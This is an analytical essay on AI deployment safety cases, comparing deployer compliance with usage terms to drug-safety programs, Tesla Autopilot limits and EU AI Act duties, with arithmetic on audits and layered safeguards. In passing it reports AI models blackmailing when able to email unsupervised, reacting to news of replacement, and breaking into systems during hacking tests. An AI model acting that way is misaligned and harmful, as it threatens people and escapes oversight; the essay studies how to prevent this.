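The FDA requires the manufacturers of some dangerous drugs to control who can get them. The best-known example is iPLEDGE, the program for the acne drug isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. iPLEDGE has long required patients who could become pregnant to test negative for pregnancy before receiving each month's supply.

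The program for fast-acting fentanyl is a well-documented example of how such controls can fail. These lozenges, tablets and sprays contain a very strong opioid. The FDA approved them only for sudden pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock and have built up a tolerance. Since March 2012, doctors, pharmacies, distributors and patients have had to enrol before they can prescribe, sell, ship or use the drugs. Doctors and pharmacists complete training, patients sign an agreement, and distributors promise to ship only to enrolled pharmacies. Similarly, an AI developer could train and register every deployer before issuing an access key.

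Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, examined all 99,601 prescriptions for these drugs that Medicare's drug plans paid for between 2010 and 2014. Prescribing fell by 27% when the program began. About a year later it started to climb and returned to near its old level, even though fewer doctors were prescribing. The program seems to have deterred occasional prescribers while the remaining ones prescribed more.

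Over the whole period, 72% of the prescriptions went to patients with no cancer diagnosis that year. The program did not significantly change that share on the study's main measure. Prescriptions initially fell by 27.0% for patients without cancer and 26.9% for patients with it, so the paperwork deterred proper use about as much as improper use. On a broader definition of cancer, the share going to patients without it initially fell by 7% but then rose again.

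The program did better on opioid tolerance. Before it began, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients with no known tolerance. That share fell by more than a fifth when the program started and kept falling.

Rollman and colleagues, who obtained the program's own assessments through public records requests, found a less encouraging result. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that five years in, between 34.6% and 55.4% of patients prescribed these drugs were not tolerant to opioids. This is hard to reconcile with the improvement found by Fleischman and colleagues, whose data covered only Medicare patients and stopped in 2014. They also used a generous test, counting patients as tolerant if their earlier opioid doses were high enough over any one of several periods. Even so, the lower of the later figures, 34.6%, is no better than the rate before the program began.

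Most doctors knew the rule. In a survey a year after the start, only 11.6% of prescribers wrongly said they could give the drugs to patients without tolerance, and later surveys found similar levels of misunderstanding. Caleb Alexander, who co-wrote the study, said the FDA and the manufacturers had "overly relied on surveys", according to Medical Xpress (2019). An AI developer that asks deployers to confirm they understand the approval rule would likewise learn little about whether they follow it.

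The program also had a plan for dealing with doctors who broke the rules. But Hasty and Fisher (2019), in *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) program shows high rates of inappropriate prescribing*, reported no evidence, after five years, that the program had removed any doctor for inappropriate prescribing. Losing access to the drugs could have been a serious penalty for a pain specialist, but the chance of it was apparently close to zero. The FDA announced stricter requirements in 2019 (Healio, 2019).

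Manufacturers had a financial motive to increase prescriptions. The rebound coincided with the rise of Subsys, a fentanyl spray. Fleischman and colleagues cite reports that its maker used aggressive and possibly illegal sales tactics, and helped doctors and patients through the program's requirements. AI developers also earn more when customers use their models more, so they have a motive to treat registration as a formality.

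#### What worked in Spain

Spain tried several measures against off-label use of the same drugs, so the measures can be compared. *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl* (García-Sempere, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) covers the region of Valencia, where doctors wrote about 1,800 prescriptions a week for these drugs to treat pain unrelated to cancer. *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022* (Pozuelo, Abdala-Kuri and colleagues, 2026) covers total use in a province of the Canary Islands.

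| Measure | Where the study measured it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists review each off-label case with its doctor, for 10 weeks in 2016 | Valencia | About 190 fewer prescriptions a week at once, then a slow decline |
| A second review lasting 6 weeks in 2017, with extra forms and patient consent | Valencia | A much steeper fall, which reversed soon after the review ended |
| A national warning letter in February 2018 | Both | No clear benefit |
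| From April 2019, prescribing software requires an approved reason for new prescriptions | Canary Islands | A steady fall |
| From July 2021, a check before a pharmacy can dispense a new treatment | Canary Islands | A faster fall |

In the Canary Islands province, annual use fell by 55% between 2018 and 2022, compared with 34% in Spain as a whole. The cancer death rate there stayed almost flat, so a drop in genuine need probably doesn't explain the fall.

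These figures cover only packages sold, not why patients received them, so Pozuelo and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall was in off-label use, or whether some doctors simply picked an approved reason from the menu. The results varied by island. On El Hierro, which has about 11,000 people, use more than quadrupled, although a few extra patients could account for that.

The measures that lasted changed the system that every new prescription passed through. The health authorities ran that system, and doctors could not switch the requirement off. In the terms used earlier for AI limits, the requirement was a barrier, while the warning letter depended entirely on whether the reader followed it. The reviews in Valencia fell in between. They led doctors to stop or change about a third of the treatments they covered, but the strictest review lost its effect when the extra checking stopped.

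The nearest equivalent for the email agent would be a mail tool that runs on the developer's servers and requires approval before sending a message. It would share a weakness with the Canary Islands software, which could require a doctor to enter an approved reason but could not verify that the reason was true of the patient. Similarly, the mail tool could require the receptionist to click to approve a message but could not verify that the receptionist had read it.

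### Where the comparison breaks down

Off-label prescribing is lawful, and the US Supreme Court has called it "an accepted and necessary corollary" of the FDA's work. Doctors who prescribe off-label are not disobeying anyone, whereas a deployer that drops a required approval queue is breaking a contract. The 21% or 25% of prescriptions that are off-label are therefore not an estimate of how many deployers will break their terms. The fentanyl program is a fairer comparison, because it set conditions for access and could in principle remove people who broke them.

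Contracts should make deployers more compliant than doctors who only receive advice, at least where the developer enforces them. But professional standards should make doctors more compliant than deployers. Doctors train for years, and they can lose their licences or face malpractice suits. They also have a duty to base off-label decisions on sound evidence, according to *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024). Anyone with a credit card, by contrast, can deploy an AI agent. If doctors skipped most of the liver tests for a drug that could kill their patients, a developer can't safely assume that a software firm will keep up a dull precaution for years just because the terms require it.

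But training also gives doctors the confidence to overrule a label. A small company that knows little about AI might follow the developer's instructions because it has no opinion of its own. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

The developer of a hosted model can cut off one deployer or all of them within hours, which a drug maker cannot do. Janssen could stop selling cisapride, but it could not take back the pills patients already had, and about four months passed between the announcement and the end of general sales. A developer that releases downloadable weights has less control than a drug maker, because people can keep using their copies of the model indefinitely, whereas a patient's supply of pills eventually runs out.

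The two also differ in how many people a single decision can affect. One bad prescription usually harms one patient, and a doctor who sees a bad reaction can change the treatment. One software firm that leaves out the approval queue can expose the patients of several hundred dental practices on the same day. The agents all run on the same model, so they could react to the same trigger in the same way. A compliance rate that would be tolerable for a drug might therefore be much too low for an AI agent.

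Regulators also hear about some drug injuries. Reports of heart problems and deaths among cisapride users gave Janssen and the FDA a reason to act when doctors kept ignoring the warnings. But a person who receives a threatening email from an AI agent may not know that an agent wrote it, which company's model the agent used, or that someone was supposed to approve it.

### Drug-style labels for AI

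Some scholars have applied the idea of off-label use directly to medical AI. The FDA had authorised almost 700 devices that use AI by October 2023. *Regulating the Off-Label Use*, a law journal article, points out that doctors may use these devices off-label too.

The article argues that off-label use of an AI system is riskier than off-label use of a drug, because doctors know medicine but usually have no training in how AI fails. They may not know that a system learned mainly from one population, and they often can't find out why it gave a particular answer. If that's right, the professional judgment that makes some off-label prescribing safe is weaker when doctors use AI systems.

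The article recommends replacing the FDA's voluntary guidance with binding federal rules, supported by state and private regulation. Such rules may have limited effect, since the fentanyl program was mandatory and large numbers of patients still received the drug against its terms. Someone would need to check the facts and remove people who break the rules.

Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University have proposed a "responsible use" label for AI in health care, modelled on prescription drug labels. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi explains that the label would list a model's approved and unapproved uses, its "ingredients" (the training data), and its possible side effects. It should also state when and where the data came from, because models often do worse when used in a new place, and medical practice changes, as it did during Covid-19.

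Ghassemi gives the example of a model that reads a patient's notes and suggests billing codes. Its developer has tested it for that job and can disclose that it tends to overbill for certain conditions. A hospital could also use the model to decide which patients see a specialist, but nobody has tested it for that, so its label would warn against that use. Developers and deployers would write the first version of the label, and government health agencies could check the claims before anyone used the model on patients.

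Such a label would help a well-meaning deployer that doesn't know what the developer tested. It might also improve the models. Ghassemi expects developers to choose their data more carefully if they know they must disclose it, and that benefit doesn't depend on whether anyone obeys the label. But a label is the measure with the weakest record in medicine for preventing uses known to be dangerous. Cisapride's boxed warning named the dangerous combinations, and a year later most of the patients who shouldn't have been taking the drug were still getting it.

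## When may a maker rely on its instructions being followed?

Safety engineers treat a warning like the one on cisapride's label as a last resort. They first try to remove the hazard from the design. If they can't, they add a barrier that works whatever the user does. They rely on instructions and training only after those two steps. Machine designers call this the three-step method.

The designer of a factory press that can crush a hand might narrow the gap so that no hand fits. If the press needs a wide gap, a guard can cover it, with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the guard. A sign that reads "keep hands clear" is the last option.

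The order depends on how much correct behavior each measure needs and from how many people. An engineer narrows the gap once, and an inspector can check it with a ruler. The guard needs maintenance, and a worker in a hurry may tape down the switch. The sign works only if every worker obeys it on every stroke. If the workers make 100,000 strokes a year and obey the sign on 99.9% of them, they still put their hands in danger 100 times.

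For the email agent, the first step would be to give it no tool for sending mail. The second would be the approval queue, and the third would be a clause telling deployers to have a person approve each message. But a deployer can switch off a queue in its own code, so even with the queue, the developer is still relying on an instruction.

### What EU law will require for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act applies a similar order to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. Under the Act, a software firm that sells an email agent to a dental practice is the system's provider, and only the practice is its deployer.

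According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the law's wording as of July 27, 2026, a provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls, where appropriate, for the risks it can't eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. When choosing these measures, it must consider what knowledge and training it can expect a deployer to have, so a firm that sells to dentists can't assume that a receptionist knows as much about security as a security engineer.

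Providers must also evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Springlex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* quotes the Act's definition of this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or interaction with other systems. Given Anthropic's figures on how many Claude Code users turn off permission prompts, a provider would struggle to argue that a deployer's removal of a slow approval step was unforeseeable.

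The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The drafting is also unclear about whether the duty extends to misuse. One clause requires measures against the risks of intended use, while another refers to all the risks the provider has evaluated, which include misuse. The second reading fits the purpose of the article better, but a provider's lawyer could argue for the first.

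The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to take technical and organisational measures to use them according to their instructions. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think a system is dangerous even when they follow the instructions, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

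This turns an instruction into a legal duty, so a deployer that ignores it answers to a public authority as well as to its supplier. A legal duty improves on a contract clause because an authority can demand records that a developer may never see. But as with the fentanyl program, the duty will have little effect unless someone enforces it.

#### When the deployer changes the purpose

Suppose the dental practice starts using its appointment agent to reject job applicants. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, so this change of purpose makes the system high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the practice then takes on the provider's duties, and the software firm is no longer the provider of that system. Few dental practices could carry out the required risk management.

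The software firm would normally have to hand over documentation, describe known failure modes and give technical access for testing. The 2026 amendments made these duties more specific, but they exempt a firm that has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The exemption is fair to a firm that never wanted that business, but it leaves a deployer that ignores the restriction with no right under this article to learn how the system fails. That deployer probably needs the information more than anyone.

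The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough to avoid the high-risk rules if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those uses. If the software firm's advertisement showed the agent sorting CVs, its system would count as high-risk from the start. The guidelines aren't binding, and the May 2026 version was a draft for consultation.

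A clear and consistent exclusion can therefore move legal responsibility from the firm to the practice. But it does not make the job applicants any safer, and a safety case has to show that people are safe, whoever is legally responsible.

#### What applies now

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The EU postponed the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. By then, standards bodies had published one standard and were still working on the rest.

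| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| New ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without consent | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2, 2028 |

The amending regulation also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly. An AI recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 and stays the same could remain exempt indefinitely, unless it is intended for a public authority.

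The new ban on sexual images leaves makers the least room to rely on instructions. A firm may not sell a system whose design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" unless adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards reliably prevent them. A licence term that forbids users to make the images, like the one in Stable Diffusion's licence, would not be enough on its own. The ban is too new for anyone to know how strictly regulators will interpret "adequate".

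#### Rules for general-purpose models

Articles 9 and 26 apply to high-risk systems, not to the models inside them. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model has separate duties, such as documenting the model for firms that build on it. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the 2026 amendments did not postpone these duties. A company that makes both the model and the product can have duties at both levels.

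When a model goes into a high-risk system, the developer and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

A firm that modifies a model can become the provider of the new version. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidance, which is one third of the original model's training compute. Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. The researchers who cheaply undid Llama 2-Chat's safety training would have fallen far below the threshold.

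An agent that only answers a dentist's mail is probably not high-risk. In that case, Article 26 would not oblige the practice to follow the approval rule even after 2027, and the developer would still depend on its contract.

### Driver assistance on the wrong roads

Carmakers and safety investigators have argued for almost a decade about when a maker may rely on drivers to follow its instructions. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot controlling its speed and steering. An oncoming truck turned left across its path. Neither Autopilot nor the driver braked, and the car went under the trailer, killing the driver.

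Autopilot was a "Level 2" system, which can steer and control speed but needs a driver to watch the road constantly. It could not reliably detect crossing traffic, so the owner's manual told drivers to use it only on limited-access roads, where vehicles join and leave by ramps and do not turn across traffic. The highway near Williston had ordinary junctions, so it was not one of these roads.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but can't make rules, found in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the truck driver should have given way and that the car's driver was not paying attention. The NTSB also blamed Autopilot's design for letting the driver stop watching the road for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against.

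Tesla could have enforced its own instruction about where to use Autopilot. The system already would not run in some conditions, such as when the driver wasn't wearing a seat belt, and it used GPS and road data to identify the type of road. But it did not use that information to restrict where it ran. Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017) reported that Autopilot would steer at up to 90 mph on roads the instruction excluded. The NTSB's chairman said the system had "worked as designed".

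The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards to confine driving automation to the conditions it was designed for. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which, unlike the NTSB, regulates cars, to find a way to verify that they had done so. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, had already argued that these systems should enforce their own limits instead of relying on users.

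The second half of the investigation, on the driver's attention, bears directly on approval queues. During 37 minutes of automated driving, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds, and once went almost six minutes without detecting them. The NTSB thought even a stricter version of this check would be poor, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. Likewise, a receptionist can click "send" without reading what is being sent. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* cites decades of research in several industries showing that people are poor monitors of automation.

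#### What the carmakers did

After the crash, Tesla made Autopilot vary how soon it warned a driver whose hands were off the wheel, depending on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. By early 2020 the other five carmakers had replied formally to the NTSB's recommendations, and the NTSB's chairman complained publicly that Tesla had not.

During the investigation of a very similar fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, Tesla argued that limits on where a system may operate don't apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is appropriate to use it.

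In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation into misuse of Autopilot, Tesla recalled about two million US cars for a software update. The update added more prominent warnings and extra checks on drivers who used automated steering away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could temporarily lose access to the feature. The update made the instruction harder to ignore, but drivers could still use automated steering on roads other than those the manual recommended.

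In April 2024 NHTSA opened another inquiry, to determine whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing. The regulator noted that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. Like most of the limits on an email agent, that part was a default setting and did not prevent the behavior it was meant to limit.

The Williston case shows that Tesla chose to rely on the manual, since it knew about the danger, had warned drivers about it, and had software that could tell one kind of road from another. The crashes do not establish how many lives a strict road limit would save. Estimating that would require data on how far people drive with Autopilot on each kind of road, and on how often the same drivers would crash without it.

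A model developer is often in a weaker position than Tesla, which built the whole car. The developer of a hosted model is more like a company that supplies engines to thousands of car factories. It can't see whether the dental practice has an approval queue, so it can't simply make the model refuse to run without one.

### When the user knows better

Tesla's argument about drivers has some merit. A driver can see roadworks that the car's map doesn't show, and may know a straight, empty road where the system works well despite an occasional junction. The same reasoning supports doctors who prescribe off-label for a child with no approved treatment. People close to a situation often know things that a maker cannot, and a hard limit stops them from using that knowledge.

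Makers also can't foresee every use, especially of a product that can do thousands of jobs. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose and risk classification of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern. A developer that tried to block every conceivable misuse would also block much ordinary work, and its customers would look for ways around the limits or move to a competitor. The AI Act makes some allowance for this by requiring providers to consider only reasonably foreseeable misuse and by letting deployers decide how to organise the human oversight that a provider calls for.

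However, the argument about foresight is weak when a developer's safety case depends on keeping condition C out of deployment, because the developer has already written C down. For example, a developer that has seen its model blackmail someone when the model could send email unsupervised would struggle to claim later that it did not foresee unsupervised email.

The argument about judgment is stronger. The dental practice's permission policy stopped its agent from telling a patient when her appointment was, and the practice was better placed than any developer to see that this rule did more harm than good. But a good decision also requires knowing how the system behaves. The receptionist knows the patients but doesn't know how the model behaves when it reads that it will be replaced. The driver near Williston could see the road but may not have known that Autopilot would miss a truck crossing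 it. A maker that leaves a decision to its users therefore has to tell them how the system fails, which is one reason the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for high-risk systems to describe foreseeable misuse that could cause harm.

Some rules, such as having a lawyer check a letter, have to remain instructions because software can't enforce them. A law firm at least has the training to follow that rule and a professional reputation to lose if it doesn't. The approval rule for email is much less suited to being left as an instruction. It requires people who don't know why it matters to pay constant attention to a dull task, and the developer could enforce most of it through its own mail tool.

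Requiring every deployer to use that tool would be too rigid, because some will have tested an automatic check that catches more than a tired receptionist does. The developer could make the tool compulsory but grant exceptions to deployers that show their alternative works. Those deployers could still use their own judgment, and the developer would know who they are.

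## How much weight can a safety case put on deployers' compliance?

A developer has to decide how far to trust the deployers it exempts from its compulsory mail tool, or all deployers if it has only a contract clause. Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that decision.

### A simple model

The expected number of incidents in a year is the product of four numbers:

expected incidents = *N* × *b* × *t* × *m*.

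*N* is the number of deployments, and *b* is the share that break the term. *t* is the chance that a breach creates the full triggering condition, and *m* is the chance that the model then misbehaves. For the email agent, a breach means it can send mail with nobody checking. Most models in the experiments also needed some motive before they misbehaved often, so *t* should be well below 100%.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 50,000 companies each run an email agent on the same model. If 2% of the companies break the approval rule, 1,000 agents send mail unsupervised. If 5% of those agents encounter a motive to misbehave during the year, 50 meet the triggering condition. If the model misbehaves in 10% of those cases, the developer should expect 5 incidents that year.

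Published risk models have a similar structure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates yearly damage from the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers its model Claude Mythos Preview, separates the chance that the model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds.

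Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls a similar formula from Anthropic an accounting identity that is true but not obviously useful, because it is unclear how anyone would add up the harm. The complaint is fair because if *b*, *t* and *m* could each be three times higher or lower than the figures above, the estimate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 135 incidents.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, call their own, more elaborate model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more helpful than no model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds that a numerical prediction is much easier to prove wrong than one that uses a word like "significantly".

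The model is most useful for showing which assumptions the answer depends on. For example, *t* and *m* have to describe the deployments that break the rule, which may be quite unlike the ones the developer has studied. The person who ran the matplotlib agent had let it publish without approval and had also told it "Don't stand down". Anthropic similarly worries that the situations that bring out an AI model's rare bad behavior may also be good opportunities to do damage, though it expects such coincidences to be rare.

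### When the same person controls both safeguards

Suppose the developer also supplies a filter that runs in the deployer's own software and holds any outgoing message that looks like a threat. The filter fails in 1% of the deployments that break the approval rule and works perfectly in the rest. The expected number of incidents falls from 5 to 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years.

Now suppose that 60% of the deployers who break the approval rule also switch off the filter. Their deployments account for 3 of the original 5 incidents, and the filter stops nearly all of the other 2. The developer should expect about 3 incidents a year, 60 times as many as it thought.

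The chance that two safeguards both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails *when the first has failed*. A developer can use the second safeguard's ordinary failure rate only if the two fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers of defence but nobody works out how much protection a layer adds.

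Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much it can matter whether safeguards fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once in one case out of ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case out of ten if they always fail together. In the second case, nine of the ten safeguards add no protection.

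A developer that measured only the filter's average failure rate would miss the problem. If the filter also fails in 1% of the deployments that keep the approval rule, its failure rate across all 50,000 is about 2.2%. Multiplying 5 incidents a year by 2.2% would lead the developer to expect 0.11 a year, when the true figure is 3. The average is low mostly because it includes so many deployers who keep the approval rule and so hardly need the filter.

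The 60% is made up, but the true figure could well be high. Dung and Mai list several causes that could make different methods of training safe models fail together. One is unwillingness to accept a "safety tax", meaning what must be given up to keep a system safe. This could also affect deployers. A dental practice that drops the approval queue because it delays the mail will probably also dislike a filter that does the same. A practice that forgot to set up the queue is more likely to have left the filter on.

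Safeguards can fail together even when different people build them. Knight and Leveson, cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), studied programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

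Anthropic found a serious case of linked failure in its own systems. For eleven months, the filters that should stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A single setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic could not tell from the logs that the filters were off. Outside vendors had vetted the people with access, but many of the vendors did so poorly.

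Anthropic later had a model search the 133 million exchanges, and staff read 92 of the flagged conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, the company raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said there were more likely to be similar problems it did not know about.

If the filter for the email agent runs on the developer's servers, a deployer that drops the approval queue can't also switch off the filter. The expected number of incidents goes back to about 0.05 a year, assuming the filter fails 1% of the time. But a shared filter can fail for everyone at once. If it works everywhere in 99 years out of 100 and nowhere in the other year, the average is still 0.05 incidents a year, but all 5 incidents expected over the 100 years happen in the year it fails.

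### What evidence could support a compliance rate?

A developer would need evidence for its own value of *b*. The published studies measured compliance with other rules, so the developer would have to audit its own deployers.

Suppose a developer picks *n* deployments at random, inspects them, and finds no breach. If the true breach rate is *b*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *b*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *b* gives about 3/*n*. If the breach rate were higher, at least 95% of such samples would contain a breach.

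When a sample contains no violations, the "rule of three" puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the violation rate at about three divided by the sample size. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no complications. So 300 clean audits support a claim that fewer than 1% of deployers break the approval rule, and a claim of fewer than 0.1% needs about 3,000.

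Getting 3,000 clean audits is hard even when breaches are rare. If the true breach rate were 0.05%, a sample of 3,000 would contain at least one breach about 78% of the time. After finding one, the developer would need about 4,750 audits in total, with no second breach, to support the same claim.

The limit also applies only to the underlying rate. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn that people have wrongly extended the rule of three to predict how many events a future sample will contain.

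#### Audits that are worth less than they seem

The rule requires independent trials (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*), but deployments of an AI model may not be independent. Suppose 3,000 dental practices bought their agents from ten software firms, each of which installs the same code for all its customers. The developer has in effect audited ten firms, and ten clean results are compatible with a breach rate of up to about 26%.

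Anthropic's break-ins during hacking tests were clustered in this way, since all four happened in test environments built by the same outside partner. The company had already disclosed three when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which adds a fourth, from January 2026.

The fourth incident also shows that a search for incidents can miss some. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test runs, left out a set of runs that also had internet access. The company noticed them in August while gathering records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

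An audit could also miss breaches. An inspector might see that a practice has an approval queue but not that a script approves every message. If audits detect only a share *d* of breaches, the upper limit rises to 3/(*n* × *d*). At 50% detection, the developer would need 6,000 clean audits instead of 3,000 to reach the same limit.

It would take less work to wait and see whether anything goes wrong. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

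A clean record is reasonable evidence against frequent, obvious disasters but weak evidence about the email agent. If the true rate is 3 incidents a year, a given month has a 78% chance of having none. The developer may also never hear about most incidents. If it learns of only one in ten, it has a 74% chance of hearing of none in a year.

### When one breach is enough

Without a filter, the model would cause 250 incidents a year if every deployer broke the approval rule, and 5 if compliance were 98%. If each incident is a threatening email to one person, that compliance spares 245 people a year from receiving one, and a safety case should be able to count that benefit.

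Now suppose the agent works in a laboratory, where a single incident could start an epidemic. If incidents are independent and *E* are expected per year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − *e*^(−*E*). Compliance that prevents 98% of incidents but leaves 5 expected per year lowers this chance only to 99.3%.

That chance falls to 1% only if no more than two of the 50,000 deployers break the term. Showing this with random samples would take about 75,000 clean audits, more than the number of deployments, so the developer would have to inspect every deployment.

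A 1% chance is still far too high for an epidemic, for which the limit in Buhl and colleagues' example was one in ten million a year. With the same *t* and *m* as before, a single deployer in breach creates a 0.5% chance of an incident, 50,000 times that limit. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommend lower limits for worse outcomes and point out that aviation already works this way.

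The incidents may not be independent, since all the agents run on the same model. The 10% for *m* could mean that each agent has a one-in-ten chance of misbehaving, or that there is a 10% chance the model has a flaw that makes nearly every agent misbehave in the triggering condition. The expected number of incidents is 5 in both cases, but with a shared flaw there is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of about 50. At least one incident is then much less likely, but a 10% chance of so many is still a terrible risk.

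The speed of the harm also matters. The safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues covers inexperienced people who would need at least two weeks of effort to attempt large-scale harm. In their simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit after someone finds a way around all the safeguards. A developer that fixes the problem or restricts access within one month therefore stays below the limit. They concede that this kind of case is hard to make when a few requests can do serious damage. Blackmail is one such harm, since an agent can do it with a single email.

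### Careless and hostile deployers

The calculation so far uses the same *t* and *m* for everyone who breaks the term. Suppose instead that 990 of the 1,000 are careless deployers who forgot the approval queue or never read the rule, and the other 10 are hostile and want the agent to do harm. The careless deployers still cause about 5 incidents. The hostile ones set up the triggering condition on purpose and keep trying until the model misbehaves, so *t* and *m* are both close to 100% for them. They cause at least 10 incidents, or two thirds of the total.

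Reminders and better default settings might halve the number of careless breaches, which would prevent two or three incidents a year but do nothing about the hostile deployers. Random audits would not help much either, because a sample of 3,000 deployers would miss all ten hostile ones more than half the time, even if none tried to hide. Developers have a better chance of stopping hostile deployers by vetting customers and running filters that customers can't remove.

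Hostile deployers matter less for the approval rule than for a danger like biological weapons. Someone who wants to send threats can do so without an AI agent, but a model might give someone who wants to build a biological weapon abilities they lack.

Part of the safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues depends on the claim that nobody outside the developer is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. This is believable for filters on the developer's own servers, but false for an approval queue in the deployer's code, which any deployer can delete.

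### How much credit should compliance get?

A safety case has to use some value for *b*. The table gives three ways to choose it, each reasonable in some circumstances.

| Credit for compliance | Value of *b* in the safety case | Facts that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | One breach could be catastrophic; anyone can become a deployer; a breach leaves no trace that the developer can see |
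| Partial | The upper limit from audits | There are few deployers; the developer has vetted them; its monitoring can detect this kind of breach |
| Full, as for a professional duty | Low, based on the profession's record | Deployers hold licences they could lose; they understand the reason for the rule; people who suffer harm can recognise it and complain |

A safety case usually gives deployers' compliance **no credit** when it makes what Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call a "control argument", which is that the restrictions on a system prevent it from causing a catastrophe. The argument assumes that some users and some models will pursue their best strategy for causing one. Testers then look for those strategies and try to show that the restrictions defeat them.

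If a developer assumes that every deployer will break the rules, the safety case's conclusion doesn't depend on the compliance of 50,000 strangers, but the developer may withhold a product that nearly all of them would have used safely. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues worry that overly conservative evaluations will "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. This objection has some force when the risk is threatening emails, but very little when it is an epidemic, because a mistake would do much more harm.

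**Partial credit** suits a developer with few customers. Anthropic, for example, gives direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations. It is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 but has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If the email agent had 40 deployers instead of 50,000, the original figures would give 0.004 incidents a year, or one every 250 years. The developer could also inspect all 40 instead of estimating the breach rate from a sample.

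In its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave limits on access more than partial credit by leaving out every danger that began with use outside the company, on the grounds that the model was not on general release. That same month, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an access key. The Next Web reports that this exposed Mythos Preview, without its biology filters, for about two weeks.

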